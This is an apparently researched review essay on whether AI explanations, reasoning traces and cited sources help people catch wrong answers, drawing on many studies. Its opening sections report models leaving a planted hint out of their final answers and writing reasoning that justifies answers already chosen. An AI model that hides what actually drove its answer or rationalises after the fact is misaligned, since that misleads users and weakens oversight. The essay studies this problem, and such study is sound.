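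The hints always favoured a wrong option, so all these answers were wrong unless the answer key was mistaken. A reader of the full trace would have had some warning about roughly seven in ten of them. But a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces and only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning, as Palod and colleagues point out, so users may never see a hint that appears only in the trace.

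Young concludes that models systematically suppress the hint in their final answers. A simpler explanation is that the models were prompted to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, the user doesn't learn why the model chose its answer.

The experiment also makes it unusually easy to report what went wrong, because it plants the cause of the error. Most hallucinations have no planted cause. If a model invents a birthday, a truthful explanation would be that it produced a plausible date. In ordinary use, a suggestion in the prompt is also often right, so an explanation that mentions following one gives the user a reason to check the suggestion but doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

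Another test, used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), finds when a model settles on its answer by cutting its reasoning short after each sentence and asking for the answer at that point. Once the answer stops changing, the remaining sentences probably justify a conclusion the model has already reached. They can still be faithful, since they may give the real reasons for that conclusion. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning more often on questions where the model leaned only weakly towards an answer. Models also tend to make more mistakes on such questions, so their reasoning may be less faithful in the cases where users most need a warning.

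### Asking a model why it went wrong

Ordinary mistakes can have causes that nobody would guess from the answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found such mistakes in real conversations and investigated them by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11, and it gave the range as 2 to 9. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The names had apparently misled the model about what the arithmetic did.

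An explanation such as "I went by the names and didn't work through the arithmetic" would be a good warning. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to write explanations of this kind about their own behaviour, then tested whether the explanations helped other models predict which changes to a prompt would alter that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

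Training worked better when the model only had to answer yes or no to a proposed change, such as renaming the inputs. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers. The comparison covered only two small models, and earlier studies have reached different conclusions. If the finding holds more widely, a model asked why it gave an answer is in much the same position as an outsider reading the conversation.

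The study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* collected explanations before and after its six models learned that they were wrong. The models read three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal and cautious answer. When DeepSeek V4 had no information about where the texts came from, it attributed his answer to one of the adults 90% of the time. The models gave a short reason for each match, and the reasons they gave for this text were sensible even though they pointed to the wrong person: signs of emotional maturity or a later stage of life.

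In 603 sessions, the models then received the correct ages and had to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4's explanations appeared to be the most self-critical, with 68 of 114 using some form of the word "stereotype", compared with 18 of 96 for Claude Fable 5. But on the texts without context, DeepSeek V4 had matched only 23% correctly, with an average confidence of 88, while Claude Fable 5 had matched 94% correctly, with an average confidence of 67.

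These later explanations could not have warned anyone, because the models had already seen the right answers. Counting uses of the word also can't distinguish a model criticising its own reasoning from one using the word in another way. The study's three texts were on one topic, in one language, and chosen because they go against stereotype, so its error rates don't carry over to other tasks. But the study does show that a model can fluently diagnose a bias while being more prone to it than other models.

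### Can a reader find the mistake?

An unfaithful explanation can still reveal an error if it contains an obviously wrong step. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to write the reasoning that might have led a student to a given wrong answer. Some solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step to reach the wrong answer. One derived 18 and arbitrarily changed it to 36. Another reached 10, then subtracted for no reason to get 4.

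A careful reader would catch these mistakes. But they appear because the model had reached the right answer and then had to abandon it. A model that is simply mistaken never reached the right answer, so its reasoning doesn't have to contain such a break.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions that appear only when two answers are compared. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One question was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no, because India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have answered yes, but it answered no in 63% of 200 attempts. In the example printed in the paper, its explanation was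 that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers flagged a pair of questions when the model was much less accurate on one than on the other and its errors followed a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. They flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but only two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning limit. Probes showed that a model's internal activity partly encoded the leaning before the reasoning began, which suggests that some of its arguments justified an answer it already favoured. Some differences within pairs might instead arise because different wording leads a model to recall different facts.

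This kind of contradiction is rare in the better models, and all the models tested are now old. When a question compares two things, a user can check for the contradiction by also asking the question the other way round. Someone who reads only one of the answers may find its argument sound.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that wrong answers can be well argued. Akimitsu tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer and a full worked solution. A second version of each problem added a short passage that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. A separate model, Grok 4.3, graded the replies against the worked solutions, and its grades matched another grader's on 97.6% of a sample. The table covers the replies where Akimitsu asked for a complete explanation.

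| Share of replies | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Reply contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Adding the passage made the models wrong much more often, about half the time, but their answers followed from their reasoning almost as often as before. Even if every reply with missing or incoherent reasoning was wrong, more than half of the wrong answers still followed from the reasoning given. The models usually made the mistake when setting up the problem, and their later steps were consistent with it.

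A grader with the worked solution could easily identify the bad reasoning, but would already have the correct answer and wouldn't need the explanation as a warning. Akimitsu concludes that detecting these errors requires something outside the reply, such as a known answer or an independent solution.

Doctors also find it hard to agree on what is wrong with an explanation. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), seven annotators with medical training examined what models had written about 20 published cases. For one case, GPT-4o produced a tidy timeline of the patient's illness. One doctor objected that it left out a gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another said it ignored the timing of two visits to the doctor, and a third said it put findings at the wrong points in the timeline. Across all cases, the annotators'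 agreement on the type of hallucination was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Omissions are especially hard to find because they don't make any sentence in the explanation false.

### Right answers with bad reasoning

A flawed explanation is a useful warning only if correct answers usually come with sound explanations. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 50% and 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that scored below the study's threshold for soundness. This share was highest on questions that require combining facts. A user who rejected every answer with reasoning below that threshold would reject at least half of each model's correct answers.

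Stronger models probably do better, though the studies use different standards. In Akimitsu's results for the original problems, 62.2% of replies had the right answer and 57.9% had the right reasoning, so at least 7% of the right answers lacked correct reasoning. That share includes replies with no explanation.

A right answer can also come from something the explanation leaves out. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested 14 models on medical questions and found that average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they removed the answer options. This suggests that models often use the options to find the answer, although some of the drop is expected because the models can no longer pick the right option by luck. A medical explanation would normally give only the clinical reasons for the answer, not how the model used the options.

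Another problem is that long reasoning traces often contain mistakes that the model later corrects or ignores. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the steps in 1,260 traces from five models, covering mathematics, science and argument. In the models trained to reason, most incorrect steps did not contribute to the final answer. A reader who finds a mistake in a trace therefore still has to work out whether the conclusion depends on it.

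### Length, hedging and effort

A reader who doesn't know enough to check an argument might still notice a change in style. The evidence on this is mostly indirect, because it concerns unfaithful reasoning, which can accompany a right answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.009) between the length of the reasoning and the inconsistency they measured. Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across models. The model with the longest typical traces, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ranked tenth of 12 for faithfulness, while GPT-OSS-120B ranked second with some of the shortest.

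More reasoning can even remove a warning. Arcuschin and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning limits of 1,024 and 64,000 tokens. With the lower limit, it declined to answer some questions because it lacked the information. With the higher limit, it wrote more on those questions and invented reasons to answer yes or no, so it gave wrong or unsupported answers instead of abstaining. The overall rate of inconsistency rose only slightly.

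Akimitsu tested something closer to hedging by asking the models, in a separate conversation, to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Ratings were 0.18 points lower on average when the problem included the irrelevant passage, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They should have been higher if the models recognized the passage as an obstacle. The passage lowered accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easiest in their original form, by 17.6 percentage points on the easiest quarter compared with 6.1 on the hardest. Part of that gap arises because the models never solved many of the hardest problems, so the passage could not make them do worse on those.

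None of these studies directly compares the wording of right and wrong explanations from the same model. Their style may differ for some models and tasks, but a user could not know in advance which differences to look for.

### How reasoning prevents errors without exposing the rest

Writing out reasoning often makes answers more accurate. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* tested 11 models on seven kinds of medical task, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%. In economics, Akimitsu found that asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points.

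*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) seems to contradict this. On its medical tests, models that reason before answering hallucinated slightly more often than the others (68.7% compared with 64.7%). It reports that written reasoning made the answers better organised but also carried early false premises forward. The comparison is weaker evidence about reasoning itself, because the models in the two groups also differ in other ways. The tests were also meant to provoke failures, so the rates are much higher than a user would normally see.

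The gains are real, and Lee and colleagues found one way they may arise. Models often check a step in the middle of their reasoning and correct it within the next few steps. They did this about 19 times per trace, compared with six checks of the final answer. The corrected steps were more likely to be right than the ones they replaced, and more likely to lead to a correct final answer. Checks of a finished answer are less useful. Most end by restating the answer, whether or not it is correct, according to earlier research that Lee and colleagues cite.

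But when a model corrects its visible mistakes, the errors that remain are mostly hard to spot. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong when it answers immediately. If it wrote out its reasoning, 20 of those errors would involve a visible flaw, and the other ten would rest on a plausible but false premise. If writing out the reasoning lets the model correct 18 of the 20 visible flaws, it makes 12 errors instead of 30, and only two of them have a visible flaw.

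In general, if a share v of the errors would have a visible flaw and the model corrects a share c of those, then

share of remaining errors with a visible flaw = v(1 − c) / (1 − vc)

In the example, v is 2/3 and c is 0.9, so the share falls from 67% to 17%. The user gets far fewer wrong answers, but the explanation is less useful for spotting those that remain.

The numbers are invented, but Akimitsu's experiment fits the pattern. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about the same amount on problems with and without the irrelevant passage, so the passage did just as much harm either way. Models that reason by default were more accurate than models with no reasoning mode, but the passage lowered accuracy by a similar amount in both groups, 11.4 percentage points for the reasoning models and 13.9 for the others. Working through the steps evidently corrected some mistakes, but it did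 not stop the models from using the irrelevant passage.

The medical study supports the same conclusion. Doctors attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. A reader can look up a drug's name or a normal laboratory value, but has to work through the case again to find a mistaken cause in an otherwise accurate account.

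## Do explanations help people catch wrong answers?

People might catch more errors with an explanation than without one, even if right and wrong answers come with similar explanations. Researchers hoped for this before chatbots wrote explanations. The field of explainable AI developed around systems built for a single task, such as predicting which patients will return to hospital. Explanations of these systems usually mark the parts of the input that most influenced the prediction. Researchers thought a doctor who saw the system relying on something irrelevant would know to overrule it.

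In early experiments, people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice, but this doesn't show that they noticed its mistakes. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate on its own than people were with its help. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI, which scored 87% by itself. People could have gained that much just by agreeing with the AI more often.

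Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its suggestion and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the suggestion. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short argument that the researchers wrote themselves, and they wrote arguments for wrong options too.

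On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's suggestion and confidence. With highlights added, they scored 88%. No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the suggestion and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the suggested answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Humans wrote the explanations for the logic questions, so fluent machine-written prose can't be the only cause of this effect.

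The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which added the case for the second-choice answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. In each set of 50 reviews, the 25 with the lowest confidence contained seven of the AI's eight mistakes but also 18 right suggestions, so being more suspicious of all 25 would have meant rejecting right suggestions as well as wrong ones.

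Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI make obvious errors led them to rely on it less.

### Checking facts with ChatGPT

Chatbots write explanations in paragraphs, which are very different from highlighted words. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested such explanations with 80 people recruited online, 16 in each of five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims based on Wikipedia, trying to fool readers. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short explanation of why it was true or false. Its verdict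 was right for 78% of the claims.

The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong. Only the groups with an ordinary explanation saw that verdict.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
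| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than a coin toss. They also spent about as long on these claims as on claims with right explanations, so they don't seem to have examined the wrong explanations more closely. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

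People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages. Overall accuracy was almost the same (74% with explanations and 73% with passages), but people given the passages made more errors on claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly and fewer on claims that it had got wrong.

When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted itself. One claim, written in deliberately flowery language, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch this kind of mistake without outside knowledge, but only if the model gives the correct facts along with the wrong verdict.

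### Arguments for and against

To try to make people harder to mislead, Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue separately that each claim was true and that it was false, then showed people the two arguments side by side. This raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the ordinary explanation was right. Both differences were statistically significant.

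Which format is better therefore depends on how often the model is right. If that share is p, the two give equally many correct judgements when

87p + 35(1 − p) = 73p + 56(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.6. Above 60%, people do better with the ordinary explanation. At ChatGPT's 78%, it led to about six more correct judgements per hundred. The calculation assumes that people would behave in the same way with a more accurate model, which the experiment didn't test.

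People who saw arguments for and against a claim mostly went with the one they found stronger, which could mislead them. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins. The argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth, but the argument for it only repeated the claim. Someone who didn't know the rankings had to choose between two confident statements.

In 26.9% of cases, people relied on both arguments reaching the same conclusion. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue the side it was given, which was a useful sign that the side was weak. GPT-3.5 may have given readers unusually many of these signs, and a newer model that can argue well for either side would give fewer.

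### The experiment with 308 people

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments on chatbot answers, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted the wrong answer in nine of them. Their confidence averaged 6.15 out of 7 when they accepted a wrong answer, compared with 5.97 when they accepted a right one.

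The researchers then suggested follow-up requests, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why its answer might be wrong. People gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Nine of the 16 also believed that ChatGPT's explanations at least partly described how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

In the preregistered main experiment, 308 participants answered yes-or-no and either-or questions with help from a fictional system called Theta. The researchers wrote 32 questions based on books of surprising facts, tested them on 50 other people, and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight of the 12 questions, of which Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly.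 Each of Theta's answers appeared alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Participants could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere and didn't tell them whether Theta was right. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta and how well they thought its response justified the answer, from 1 to 7.

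| What Theta gave | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Justification when right | Justification when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

In the first row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. This is because the questions were ones that most people get wrong on their first guess, so a wrong answer from Theta confirmed what they already believed. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use, and the differences between rows are more informative.

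Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. People caught few of the errors because they rated explanations of wrong answers as convincing as explanations of right ones, with averages of 5.51 and 5.52. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and less curious. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 27.6% when it came with one.

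In comments afterwards, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation. They treated a missing explanation as a warning, but the researchers had chosen at random which answers to explain, so a missing explanation was no sign that the answer was wrong.

Unlike explanations, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always so in practice. Even so, 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened at least one source reached the right answer 37.0% of the time and sided with the wrong answer the other 63%. When they left the sources unopened, they reached the right answer 24.2% of the time. Part of that difference may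 come from who chooses to open sources.

Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, undoing most of the sources' benefit for those answers. Si and colleagues had found something similar, although their groups were small. Their participants rejected ChatGPT's wrong verdicts 54% of the time when shown only Wikipedia passages, and 43% of the time when also shown an explanation. A developer's choice again depends on the system's accuracy. Based on the figures in the table, sources alone lead to more correct decisions only if the system is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, giving both is better because people accept more of the right answers.

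### Contradictions that people overlook

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at about half. In another explanation, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

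Every answer in this set whose explanation contradicted itself was wrong, but only a quarter of the wrong answers had such an explanation. As a warning signal, contradictions have an AUROC of about 0.63 (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) if answers with a contradiction get a low score and all others tie. Readers still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Because only a quarter of the wrong answers were affected, contradictions lowered agreement with explained wrong answers by only three or four points overall.

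Kim and colleagues didn't plant the contradictions, so the explanations with and without them were for different questions, and people may have found those three answers less plausible regardless of the contradictions. The researchers also told the model which answer to justify, and a model may contradict itself more often when justifying an answer it would not otherwise have given than when making an ordinary mistake. The researchers found these responses similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they just asked the question, but the count of three in 12 is still an unreliable estimate of how often ordinary errors come with contradictions.

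The researchers propose software that finds contradictions and highlights them. That seems sensible, since the contradictions were there and readers missed them, but it would not help with the other nine wrong answers.

### Reasoning traces and exam problems

Palod and colleagues compared reasoning traces with explanations written after the answer. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had studied these subjects but could seldom solve the problems, so they had to judge the AI's answers largely by the accompanying text. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

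The study had five groups of 25 people. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered.

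The first two columns below are the published acceptance rates. The other columns are calculated from them, using signal detection theory's formulas for discrimination and bias. A more negative bias means people were more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap | Discrimination | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 0.16 | −0.18 |
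| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The figures reported by Palod and colleagues don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The reasoning trace produced just as large a gap between people's judgments of right and wrong answers, and the other two formats produced gaps more than twice as large as the bare answer did. People also accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with the reasoning summary than with no explanation, although the paper says this happened only with the two-sided explanation.

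People accepted 54.0% of wrong answers with a reasoning trace and 54.2% without one, so the figures also don't support the paper's other main conclusion, that traces made people accept more answers whether or not they were right. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 3.8 points.

Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation mainly made people more reluctant to accept answers, whether right or wrong. This didn't lower accuracy when half of the answers were wrong, and both groups judged about 60% of them correctly. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would give 72% correct judgements with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation.

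All these differences are uncertain, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and could be off by roughly ten points either way. The significance tests in the paper's appendix all compare the two-sided explanation with another format. Accuracy with the two-sided explanation was not significantly different from accuracy with the reasoning trace (p = 0.933). It was significantly better than with the bare answer in one analysis (p = 0.032), but a simpler comparison of the same two groups gives a difference of 7.3 points with a 95% interval from −2.6 to 17.0, which includes zero. People accepted significantly fewer wrong answers with the two-sided explanation than with the one-sided one (p = 0.017), but not significantly fewer than with no explanation (p = 0.156).

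The appendix has no test of whether the trace, the summary or the one-sided explanation improved on the answer alone. The trace group was 7.4 points more accurate than the answer-only group. The two-sided explanation had almost the same advantage, so the evidence for these two formats is about equally weak.

An example in the paper suggests why arguing both sides may not help much. R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make in such a calculation, such as forgetting to halve a result, but R1 had made none of them. A model that must always produce an objection will produce one even when the answer is right, so readers can't treat the objection as a warning and still have to work out whether it applies.

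### When the reader already knows the subject

Before they saw each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for each reply.

| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
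| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best with no explanation. They had written down their own solution first and could compare it with the AI's. They did much worse with a trace or a two-sided explanation, perhaps because these gave them reasons to doubt what they knew. But the paper doesn't report group sizes or significance tests for this breakdown, and few people could have known the answers to such hard problems.

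Everyone else judged more answers correctly with any explanation than with a bare answer. People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with the two-sided explanation. People who could not solve it at all, who most resemble a user asking about an unfamiliar subject, did slightly better with the reasoning trace, but they were still right only 59% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

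After judging each answer, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes most often for the one-sided explanations (83.0%), even though these came from a model that had no part in producing the answer. They said yes for only 56.5% of the traces, which R1 wrote while working out its answer.

The counts here are calculated from the published percentages. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 55 of 62 right answers (89%) and 43 of 51 wrong ones (84%), so they barely distinguished between them. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers (53%) and 11 of 49 wrong ones (22%). Nearly all of the trace's benefit came from cases in which people found it unhelpful.

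The pattern was reversed with two-sided explanations. People who found them helpful accepted 73% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, while people who found them unhelpful accepted about half of each. This is better evidence for two-sided explanations than the overall accuracy, because it suggests that people could tell when an explanation was helping them. However, participants rated each explanation after deciding whether to accept the answer, so some may have called an explanation unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

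### Why the results differ

The results of these experiments are a little better than researchers often suggest when they say that explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are right. The table shows results for people who saw an ordinary, one-sided explanation. A wrong answer counts as caught if the person rejected it.

| Task | Right answers accepted, without and with | Wrong answers caught, without and with |
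|---|---|---|
| Checking claims (80 people) | 61%, 87% | 49%, 35% |
| Surprising facts (308 people) | 67%, 78% | 22%, 17% |
| Exam problems (125 people) | 60%, 74% | 46%, 42% |

In all three, people caught fewer wrong answers with an explanation, but their accuracy on right answers rose by more than their accuracy on wrong ones fell. Explanations seem to contain some information about whether an answer is right, and people seem to use a little of it. But explanations also make people more willing to accept answers in general, enough that they catch fewer wrong ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases in agreement, and in the study by Si and colleagues, people without an explanation didn't see ChatGPT's verdict either, so some of the change comes from the verdict alone.

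The results also depend on what explanations are compared with. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone the AI's confidence score, and adding explanations gave no further benefit. The later studies compared explanations with a bare answer or with no AI help at all, which is easier to improve on. None of them shows that an explanation would still help a person who already had a reasonably good confidence score.

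Readers' knowledge probably accounts for much of the rest. People resisted the AI's mistakes on book reviews because they could see that a review was negative. They did badly on the surprising facts because what they thought they knew was wrong. On the exam problems, people who knew the answer didn't need an explanation, and the others could rarely check one. Readers are most likely to catch an error through an explanation when they know enough to check its steps but not enough to have found the answer alone. This fits the results for people who thought they could solve the problem with more time. Their accuracy rose from 47% when they saw only an answer to more than 60% with three of the four formats.

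The models that wrote the explanations (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1 and V3) are also much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. Contradictions were the clue people used most often to spot GPT-3.5's errors. If better models contradict themselves less, as the rarity of inconsistent pairs in Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests, readers will have fewer of these clues. They will also see wrong answers less often than the participants did. Half of the answers in two of the experiments were wrong, and someone who sees one error in twenty has less reason to stay alert.

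A chatbot's tone can also affect users' judgement. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made people agree more with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Whether people used the tools depended mainly on the individual, as some always checked and others never did. The experiment with Theta showed the same split. Of its 308 participants, 45 opened a source every time they had the chance, while 189 never opened one. To reach people who never open sources, a warning has to be visible in the answer itself.

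## When do sources let a reader check an answer?

In the experiment with Theta, sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. The theory Fok and Weld (2023) propose in *In Search of Verifiability* would account for this. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer, and only if verifying takes less effort than solving the problem.

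Their main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that the maze has a way out, a person has to trust the answer or search for the route. If the AI also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall.

With a medical judgement, by contrast, an AI can mark the part of a lung scan that led it to diagnose cancer, but a doctor still has to read the scan to decide whether the shadow there is a tumour. A mark outside the lung would be a reason to doubt the diagnosis, but such obvious mistakes are rare because a system can reach a wrong conclusion from plausible evidence. Even when the doctor finds such a mistake, the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to start again and saves no time.

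Some factual questions are like the maze in that their answers are easy to check. If a user asks where Albert Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm is enough to check the answer.

On this theory, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help with a single decision. A drawn route lets a person check the exit even if the AI found the exit in some other way. The AI doesn't have to be very accurate either. If people can check every answer perfectly, accept the right ones and solve the other problems themselves, then

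accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's accuracy without help. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time would raise one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%. If the AI and the person were each right 80% of the time, they would reach 96% together. This assumes that people do as well on the problems the AI gets wrong as on the others, which is optimistic if both find the same problems hard.

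Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people helped by the AI did better than either the AI or people alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's answer and confidence had the same effect without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so knowing which explanations helped could have influenced which ones they judged easy to check.

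### Why people check some answers and not others

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer unchecked if the effort is too great. For a check that always finds the error, this amounts to checking when

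w × L > c

where w is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a mistake would cost someone 30 minutes. If one answer in ten is wrong, a check is worthwhile when it takes less than three minutes. If one answer in fifty is wrong, it has to take less than 36 seconds. So as models make fewer errors, checking has to become quicker for people to keep doing it.

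The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the right one 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which are much harder to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw the route. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than the highlighted route, and no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw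 this version accepted a wrong answer.

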